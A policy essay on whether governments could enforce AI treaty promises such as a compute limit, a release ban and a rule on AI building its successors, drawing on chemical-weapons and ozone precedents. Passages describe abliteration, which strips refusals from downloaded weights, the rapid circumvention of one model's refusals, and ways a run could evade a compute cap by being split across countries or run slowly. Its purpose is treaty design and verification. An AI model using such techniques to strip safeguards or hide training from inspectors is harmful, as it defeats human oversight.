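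Researchers have mostly been wary of this plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it, for instance through cyberattacks. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race defeats itself, because if superintelligence would give one state decisive military power, that state's rivals have strong reason to attack before it succeeds. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined whether there should be a single Western AGI project and was less certain how it would affect the race. The project might move faster or slower than several competing companies, and China might speed up in response. Forethought leaned against the idea mainly because one project would concentrate too much power.

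These warnings hardly apply to a 5 per cent stake, which would not put military officers in charge of data centres. Its diplomatic effects would fall more on sales. Quartz suggests that allies might start to question whether OpenAI is too close to its government to act independently, as Americans did with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Losing customers for that reason would reduce the stake's value without making war more likely.

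With full ownership, credibility would depend a lot on whether nationalisation came before or after a treaty. If the United States nationalised its developers first, China would have to plan for the possibility that the offer of a treaty never came. China could more easily accept a takeover as a means of keeping the promise if the treaty were already signed and foreign inspectors were already inside the data centres. France nationalised its arms factories in 1936 without a treaty to carry out, and state ownership served rearmament.

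## Have treaties restrained industries that governments did not own?

In at least two treaties, governments have promised restraint on behalf of industries they didn't own and made private companies accept the limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens commercial chemical plants to international inspectors. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer. Whether governments could do the same for AI depends on why these two treaties worked.

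### How the chemical weapons treaty binds companies

Governments could not ban the ingredients of chemical weapons outright, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves most civilian production legal, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors it.

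As OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) explains, the Chemical Weapons Convention is "not self-executing", so a company has no duties until its own country passes a law. Each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and back the ban with penalties. It must also extend its criminal law to its own nationals abroad. If the Treaty of Versailles had contained that last rule, Germany would have had to make it a crime for Hans Techel to design submarines in The Hague. The rule covers only individuals, so in an AI treaty it would apply to an American engineer who ran a banned training job in Abu Dhabi, but not necessarily to a subsidiary that the engineer's employer had set up there.

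Britain passed its law, the Chemical Weapons Act, in 1996, before the convention took effect. Companies, universities and public bodies send information to the government, which uses it to prepare the national declarations it owes the OPCW, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Phosgene is in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government must declare any site with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. Above 200 tonnes, the site is open to inspection. The thresholds are lower for the riskier chemicals in Schedule 2, and for one of them inspections start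 at 10 kilograms.

Inspectors have limited rights at a Schedule 3 plant. They must give at least 120 hours' notice, can stay only 24 hours without an extension, and can see company records only if the host government agrees that this would help. No country receives more than a combined 20 inspections a year at its Schedule 3 plants and its plants making unlisted chemicals. Companies had worried about industrial espionage. In a 1993 study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment called the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting trade secrets unavoidable, but thought companies could reduce the risk of exposure by preparing for inspections.

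In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants making unlisted chemicals and only 10 were at Schedule 3 plants. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which India (2025) described as a return to the pre-pandemic level. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so most are likely to go many years without a visit. In October 2025, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) warned that late payments by major contributors could force it to cut inspections. In March 2026 the director-general said that rising costs and poor security might prevent the OPCW from completing all the inspections planned for that year.

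National laws are also incomplete. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported passing a law, but only 130 had covered all the basic requirements, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The other 27 had no law or had not reported one. Many of them probably have little chemical industry, but a company looking for light regulation might see the lack of a law as an advantage.

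The worst known violations have nonetheless come from governments. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and then hid part of its state-run weapons programme. In March 2026, the OPCW still listed 19 unresolved questions about Syria's declarations and more than 100 sites that might have been involved. President Assad's government controlled the programme completely but did not intend to keep its promise.

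### Eighteen months without an American law

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before it could make its companies comply. The Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997, and the convention took effect five days later. The first declarations on Schedule 3 plants were due within 30 days, but no US law required companies to provide the information.

The Senate took up the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (Congressional Record, 1997) that year. The *Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998) then combined the treaty provisions with an unrelated measure against foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles. President Clinton objected to the sanctions and vetoed the whole bill in June 1998. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998) became law on 21 October as part of a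 large spending package, almost 18 months after ratification. Officials then took more than a year to write the detailed rules, and inspectors did not enter American commercial plants until 2000.

In 1998 Arms Control Today reported that, because of the American delay, several other countries were resisting pressure to ratify faster. José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, considered the delay a breach of the convention. "Everybody expects the United States to set the example," he said.

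The eventual law also weakened inspections by letting the president refuse them on national security grounds and barring inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* accused Congress of undermining the treaty's verification. Congress could weaken an AI treaty in the same way by passing a law that kept foreign inspectors out of the most sensitive data centres.

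Private industry did not cause the delay. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, had helped negotiators work out the inspection rules, and its president, Frederick Webber, appeared at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) hearing shortly before the vote. The association supported ratification partly because the convention would bar members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members starting in 2000. It said staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports.

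### How the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases and liquids that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

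The protocol limits each country's production and consumption. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments can measure it without counting every refrigerator. They multiply the tonnage of each substance by a factor for the damage it does to ozone, so a country can make more of one CFC if it makes less of another. The original treaty required richer countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later agreements required a complete phase-out by 1996 for those countries and by 2010 for developing ones, with exceptions for a few essential uses.

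Governments pass these national limits on to companies through permits. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave American producers and importers tradable allowances based on their 1986 business. Congress had empowered the agency in 1977 to regulate substances likely to harm the ozone layer, so the United States had most of the domestic power it needed ten years before it made the promise. A 1997 amendment to the protocol also required members to license imports and exports, after smugglers began selling illegal CFCs in countries that were phasing them out.

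Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. Members had to ban CFC imports from these countries starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993, and later had to restrict some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, a large exporter of household appliances and cars, joined in 1992. Members also set up a fund that has given developing countries more than $4 billion to help their factories switch to substitutes. Every country in the United Nations now belongs to the protocol.

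### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it began to support international limits, but in a letter to three senators on 4 March 1988 it still rejected a phase-out. Less than two weeks later, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

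James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), attribute the change largely to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make. A ban would create a market for more expensive replacements, and DuPont had the laboratories to develop them before most of its competitors. European officials had suspected a similar motive during the negotiations.

Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) argues that regulation came before substitutes for CFCs. No producer had a full set of substitutes ready in 1986, and companies resumed serious research only when they expected governments to act. The dates support this account. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if customers had a reason to pay for them, and the main replacement for the CFC in refrigerators went on sale around 1990. But profit may help explain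 why DuPont preferred a treaty. An environmental group had sued to make the American government regulate CFCs, and a law that applied only in the United States would have left foreign competitors free to keep selling them.

On Parson's account, governments that wait for an industry to find a safe substitute before they set limits may wait a long time.

### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 its concentration in the air had fallen only about half as fast as in the previous decade. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but leaks could not easily explain a rise in emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year. The difference in concentration between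 the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested a source in the north. CFC-11 levels in Hawaii also rose and fell with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and computer models of the winds. They found that eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The stations' measurements covered too little of the rest of the world to show where the remainder came from.

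China increased its inspections and reported closing illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. Reporting under the treaty had not revealed the production because no government had declared it. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades, whereas an illegal AI training run would leave nothing in the atmosphere for a neighbouring country to measure. Even with this evidence, scientists needed about six years to notice the problem and publish their findings.

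### What made the companies governable?

The two industries had different advantages:

| Feature | Chemical industry | CFC industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few producers | No, thousands of plants | Yes, five companies in the United States |
| Measurable output | Tonnes at each plant | Tonnes in each country, and gas in the air |
| Substitutes | Mostly unnecessary, since civilian products stayed legal | Available within a few years |
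| Industry support | Yes, before ratification | For limits from 1986 |
| Trade penalties | Ban on some sales to non-members, certificates for others | Ban on CFC trade with non-members |

Few companies produce frontier AI, and even fewer factories make their chips. This concentration helps governments only until a company publishes a model's weights. After that, anyone with a copy can make more, whereas buyers of CFCs had to return to the manufacturer.

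Compute is measurable too, but a fixed FLOP ceiling would allow more capable models as algorithms improved, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whoever makes it and whenever they make it. An AI treaty could address this by borrowing a procedure from the Montreal Protocol, which lets a qualified majority of members tighten limits on substances it already covers and binds all members to the new limits without another round of ratifications. Each country's domestic law would then have to let officials apply the new ceiling automatically. India's naval law of 1923 named a single treaty, so the legislature had to revisit it when the rules changed.

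AI compares least favourably on the availability of substitutes. DuPont could sell its refrigerator customers a different gas, often at a higher price. A developer that could not train a larger model could still offer its existing models or smaller specialised ones, but it already sells those.

Some AI executives have publicly supported slowing down, and they have the same reason as DuPont to want a rule that also binds their competitors. DuPont's record suggests treating such statements cautiously until a law looks likely. It promised in 1975 to act on the evidence, but in early March 1988 it was still telling senators that the evidence was not good enough.

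Trade penalties could work well against countries that import their chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, but they would do much less to bring in the United States or China. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the market inside the treaty was always larger than the market outside. An AI treaty without either of the two leading countries would lack that advantage.

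### What the industries did not have to give up

A sceptic could still object that neither treaty limited an industry's most valuable product. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales. Chemical companies earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, and the convention let them keep making nearly everything else. A cap on training would limit the product that Anthropic and OpenAI exist to develop.

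The best reply comes from the later history of the Montreal Protocol. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to cut them by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. By then DuPont had moved its refrigerants into a separate company, Chemours, and they were one of its main businesses. Chemours supported the cuts and already had a patented replacement to sell. So a treaty can limit one of a company's main products if the company expects to earn money from something else afterwards. A training cap would also let AI developers keep selling their existing models, which provide all their current AI revenue.

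This reply only partly answers the objection. Chemours was replacing an old product with a newer one, but a cap would stop a developer from doing the same. Governments could help developers pay for computing contracts they had signed expecting to grow, as they helped factories in developing countries replace CFCs. But the $70 billion that Anthropic alone has to pay within a year is many times what the Montreal Protocol's fund has spent in more than three decades.

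## What would a state have to control to keep a promise about AI?

The chemical and ozone treaties limited substances that governments could measure in tonnes. A promise about AI could concern how developers train a model, who can use it, or what they do with it in their own offices. A government might promise that on its territory:

- nobody will carry out a training run above a set amount of compute (a compute limit);
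- nobody will release a model with a listed capability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon (a release ban);
- nobody will use AI to build its own successor without human approval (a successor rule).

To keep these promises, a government would need power over several things that are now mostly in private hands:

| What the government must control | Who holds it now | Power that would reach it | Compute limit | Release ban | Successor rule |
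| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Developers, cloud companies, other data-centre owners | Chip register, licences for large clusters | Essential | Minor | Helpful |
| Training runs | Developers | Permission before a run, access to logs | Essential | Helpful | Essential |
| Model weights | Developers and their cloud suppliers; anyone, once published | Security rules, ban on publication | Helpful | Essential | Helpful |
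| Use inside the company | Developers | Inspectors in the building, access to records | Minor | Minor | Essential |
| Staff and know-how | Employees | Criminal law covering citizens abroad, protection for whistleblowers | Helpful | Helpful | Essential |
| Overseas sites | Subsidiaries, foreign companies, host states | Law covering subsidiaries, conditions on chip exports, agreements with hosts | Essential | Essential | Essential |

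The American government clearly has only one of these powers today, the power to set conditions on chip exports.

### A compute limit in numbers

Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about half that much. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably passed the limit.

The number of chips a run needs is its total compute divided by the work each chip does per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. In training it sustains around 4 × 10¹⁴, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs:

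10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 320,000 chips

At 2025 prices, that many H100s would cost about $10 billion. The newer GB300 is rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the same 16-bit arithmetic. If it also sustains 40 per cent of that, it does 10¹⁵ a second and the run needs about 130,000 chips. They would draw roughly 250 megawatts, as much as 200,000 American homes. A developer that trained in less precise 8-bit arithmetic might need half as many chips.

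A cheat could also take longer or use several sites:

| How the developer does the run | H100s | GB300s | Power for the GB300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days, one country | 320,000 | 130,000 | 250 megawatts |
| 90 days, three countries | 107,000 in each | 43,000 in each | 85 megawatts in each |
| One year, one country | 79,000 | 32,000 | 63 megawatts |
| One year, three countries | 26,000 in each | 11,000 in each | 21 megawatts in each |

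A 250-megawatt site is hard to hide, because it needs a large grid connection and its cooling equipment shows up in satellite photographs. A 21-megawatt site looks like an ordinary commercial data centre, so officials would need a good record of where the chips are to find one. In a country with three million GB300s, a register that missed one chip in a hundred would leave out 30,000, almost enough for a year-long run.

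A slow run gives inspectors more time to find the site. If they had a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month, they would catch a three-month run 14 per cent of the time and a year-long run 46 per cent of the time. But the smaller site might be harder to find, which would reduce that advantage.

Splitting a run between countries also creates a legal problem. If a developer did a third of the work in each of three countries, each government would find only 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its own soil. All three could honestly report that nobody had broken the limit, even though the finished model took three times that much compute. An AI treaty would have to attribute the whole run to the developer directing it, much as the Washington treaty covered ships that a party had built abroad, and governments would have to share their records.

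Developers can already train a model across distant sites. Each site trains its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange far less data than chips in one building do. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers reported that this method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training in their tests with about 500 times less communication. A year later the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit here. It is unclear how much efficiency a far larger run would lose.

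The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most it allows outside monitored facilities, would take about five years to reach that ceiling. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, in only 18 days. A hundred such clusters, linked without losing efficiency, could reach the ceiling in the same 18 days. Officials can therefore safely ignore small clusters only if they can tell when somebody links them.

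The limit would also have to fall over time. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a limit meant to hold capability steady would have to fall by almost two thirds in a year.

### The release ban and the successor rule

A release ban requires someone to test each model before customers get it. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but passing the test is weaker evidence that the model lacks one, because users may later find better ways to prompt or retrain the model.

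Governments would also have to decide whether a ban on dangerous models covers those with safeguards. If a developer could release a dangerous model as long as it refused dangerous requests, the ban would work only as well as the refusals. Amazon's researchers got around the refusals in Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Banning the capability itself would avoid this problem, but it would also keep useful models off the market, because a model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender.

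A rule on AI that builds its own successors would be harder to enforce, because it concerns work that developers do for themselves. Anthropic published a report on such AI on 4 June 2026, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as arguably more important than the company's dispute with the Commerce Department that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

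The difficulty is defining human approval. One signature before each large training run would be easy to check, but AI agents could have designed the whole run by then. If humans had to approve every change, their approval could become a formality. If 1,000 agents each proposed ten changes a day and 100 engineers reviewed them, each engineer would have less than five minutes per change in an eight-hour day.

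A state could instead limit the speed of progress, without checking who made each decision. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Inspectors would still have to work inside the company, because many experiments on training methods need too few chips to show up in satellite photographs or electricity bills.

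### Overseas sites

American companies could do some of this work abroad. The Commerce Department has let two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, each buy 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. With those chips, either company could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven months, and together they could finish it in about five and a half.

Congress could extend a training law to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The American embargo on Cuba covers companies abroad that Americans own or control, and the sanctions on Iran have done so since 2012. The host country may object, as the European Union did in 1996 when it made it illegal for European companies to obey certain American sanctions. That left subsidiaries facing contradictory laws. An American training law would work better if the host country had joined the same treaty.

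The American government has less authority over a foreign company that owns its data centre, but it could attach conditions to chip exports. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method is to send the chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This would help show whether someone had moved a chip to another country, but not what the chip was computing. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports this bill and two others on chip controls.

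Smuggling would reduce the value of these conditions. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s and a single developer had used them, it could have finished a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months.

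Engineers can also leave and take their knowledge with them. The United States could apply a criminal law to Americans abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons, but that law would not cover the company's foreign engineers once they had gone home. Prosecutors would also find it very hard to prove which training methods someone had remembered.

### Downloadable models and distillation

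Even if American companies obeyed a release ban everywhere, a foreign developer might publish a model with the same capability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's second essay in which he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their weights. Unless China joined, an American ban might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by less than a year. The delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used it, for example, to repair the software flaws that the new models can find.

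People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. In one technique, called abliteration, a user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it, without retraining the model. The model then answers most requests it used to refuse.

Downloadable models also weaken a compute limit, since a developer can start from published weights and train them further. A government that counted only the new training would miss most of the compute behind the result. The treaty would have to count the compute used to train the original model, which its publisher may never have disclosed.

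Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from that model without having its weights. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek reported training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (practice on problems with automatic grading) instead of distillation solved 47 per cent.

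A student model can therefore stay far below a compute limit while benefiting from a teacher that took much more compute to train. A treaty that froze the strongest models would eventually limit what students could learn from them, but countries outside the treaty could use distillation to catch up in the meantime.

Developers can try to stop distillation by watching for suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match. A government could require developers to check customers' identities, as banks do, but this would inconvenience millions of honest users and probably only slow a determined competitor.

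### What treaty drafts and inspection plans assume

The draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that governments have broad authority over companies. An American president who signed it tomorrow would need Congress to grant most of the power to stop private training runs and research, and to make private owners move their chips into monitored facilities.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* deals with this problem more directly. It proposes that a country could import advanced chips only after an international body had certified its regulation, so its government would first have to show that it could control its companies. The weakness is that the certifiers would need some way to pressure the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

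Both plans need a way to check what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its code, data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, check whether the fingerprints matched the record, and rerun short stretches of the training to confirm the developer's account. They wouldn't need to inspect every chip, because a large training run would leave fingerprints on thousands of them.

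Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND extended this work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat who got past one method might still be caught by another. But the researchers warned that some of the technology had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

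These methods also require power over private companies. A government would have to make a developer accept monitoring devices on its own equipment, let foreigners question its staff, and stop it from punishing employees who report violations. Trade secrets would be a serious obstacle, as they were for the chemical industry. The RAND approach is meant to keep models and data confidential, but a company would need to trust the devices before letting them near its most valuable property.

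Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists a state's ability to comply among the conditions for successful arms control. It gives the example of Britain and Germany, which both avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940 German aircraft went off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. Neither government had fully controlled its own air force. A government would probably have even less control over a private developer, which might exceed a compute limit because an engineer had miscounted. An AI treaty would therefore need a procedure for reporting and correcting honest mistakes before the other side retaliated.

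### The case for expecting secret defection

Some sceptics expect governments to cheat deliberately. The R Street Institute cites the Soviet Union, which promised to give up biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built one of the largest programmes in history without the knowledge of the countries that kept their promise. The institute argues that AI carries the same risk, and that the United States should talk to China but refuse any enforceable limit.

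The precedent is serious, and national authority over industry would not have helped. The Soviet state already controlled every laboratory involved, and it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, officially a civilian medical organisation. A government with complete power over its AI developers could similarly order one of them to train in secret. The powers in the table above would help an honest government keep its promise, but other countries would still need their own way to check that it had.

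The comparison is weaker on detection. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspection system, and a weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary-looking building. A three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be harder to hide because it needs about 130,000 of the best chips and as much electricity as a small city. Cheating would be much easier for someone willing to take a year, especially with smuggled chips, and easier still under a successor rule. On this evidence, a compute limit on very large runs is the easiest of the three promises to check, provided that governments know where nearly all the chips are.

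Sceptics and supporters also disagree about how much harm cheating would do. If one secret training run could give a country a decisive military advantage, even a small chance of missing it might be too great a risk. If the advantage lasted only until others noticed and resumed training, the treaty could survive some cheating. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from past cases that states comply mostly because they fear their rivals will respond in kind, and that a treaty's legal status matters little. Their conclusion would favour a limit with regular reports and a right to leave quickly, as the naval powers had in the 1930s.

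For now, American policy is close to what the R Street Institute recommends. The institute suggested a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. To run a hotline, a government needs little authority over companies beyond a way to learn from them when something has gone wrong.

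### The Paris Call and the White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gave officials no new power to stop a company.

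The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as the first signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but listed only nine companies, without Sakana AI. The Dutch text also adds verification to the areas where the signatories want immediate results.

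The developers' most useful pledge is to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they operate, "including during training and internal use", the activities that American and European law covers least. But the declaration doesn't specify when a developer must use these mechanisms. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect on training in a country whose authorities have set no standards for it.

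None of this is a compute limit, a release ban or a successor rule. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power.

It also has the wrong signatories for a binding promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the United States, where they are based, did not. Britain signed, but Google, which owns London-based Google DeepMind, did not. China and Meta did not sign either. France could perhaps pass a law to hold Mistral to its pledges, but neither France nor Norway could stop a company from training a model in Texas.

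### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to go further when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
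- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which is close to a successor rule. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a deal there could cover nearly all the leading developers. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

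The guardrails would need much more detail before anyone could enforce them. An inspector can count chips, but deciding whether a company is able to "step in" takes judgment. Governments would also need access to developers' internal work, which Burnham has so far requested but not required. He questioned Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about their research, asked companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help with testing.

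The main bill in the announcement, on cyber security, would bring data centres under stricter rules and make their operators report serious attacks within 24 hours. It could help protect model weights from theft, but it wouldn't require developers to get a licence to train models. In 1922 the British government asked Parliament for power over private shipyards within five months of signing the naval treaty. It would need similar power over Google DeepMind if the compact became more than a statement of principles.

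### Anthropic's training delay

Also on 30 November, Anthropic disclosed the most specific restraint any of these companies had announced. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because the top American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

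Outsiders have trouble judging how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments under that post, one reader asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that someone inside would expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. These are readers' guesses, but the first can't be checked from the announcement, which came without a record of how the company was using its chips.

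Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Amodei described as the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development. Evaluators with that access could look for signs that pretraining had continued. Their findings would be better evidence than the company's own word, but Anthropic invited them voluntarily and can end the arrangement.

### Why a company cannot promise for its government

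Suppose China agreed to delay its own training in exchange for Anthropic's delay. OpenAI and Google would have made no promise and could keep training, so China would still face American competitors. If Anthropic resumed early, China would have no government to hold responsible, because the United States would have made no international commitment.

Companies can also abandon their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train a more powerful model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, doubted that unilateral commitments made sense while competitors raced ahead. That reasoning is understandable for a single company, but it shows why another government could not rely on the pledge. A law binding every American developer would remove that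 excuse, and Anthropic could not repeal it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives a different reason for not letting Anthropic set the pace. Karpf argues that the company is winning the race, was preparing to sell shares and should not be trusted to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A leading company might well favour rules that preserve its lead. Amodei's position partly answers this objection, since he wants the government to require other companies to accept embedded evaluators and says that some forms of coordination between developers will need government support.

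In the second essay, however, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement, and a requirement to pace the development of frontier models. According to Mowshowitz, he also thinks that states should remain free to pass stronger rules in most areas, and that following the law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

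If Congress enacted the outline, the American government would gain some of the powers it lacks over training and internal use. The law would require developers to admit evaluators, including any developer that had refused to invite them. Congress would still have to decide how much of the evaluators' findings to share with foreign governments, which would otherwise know little more than they do now.
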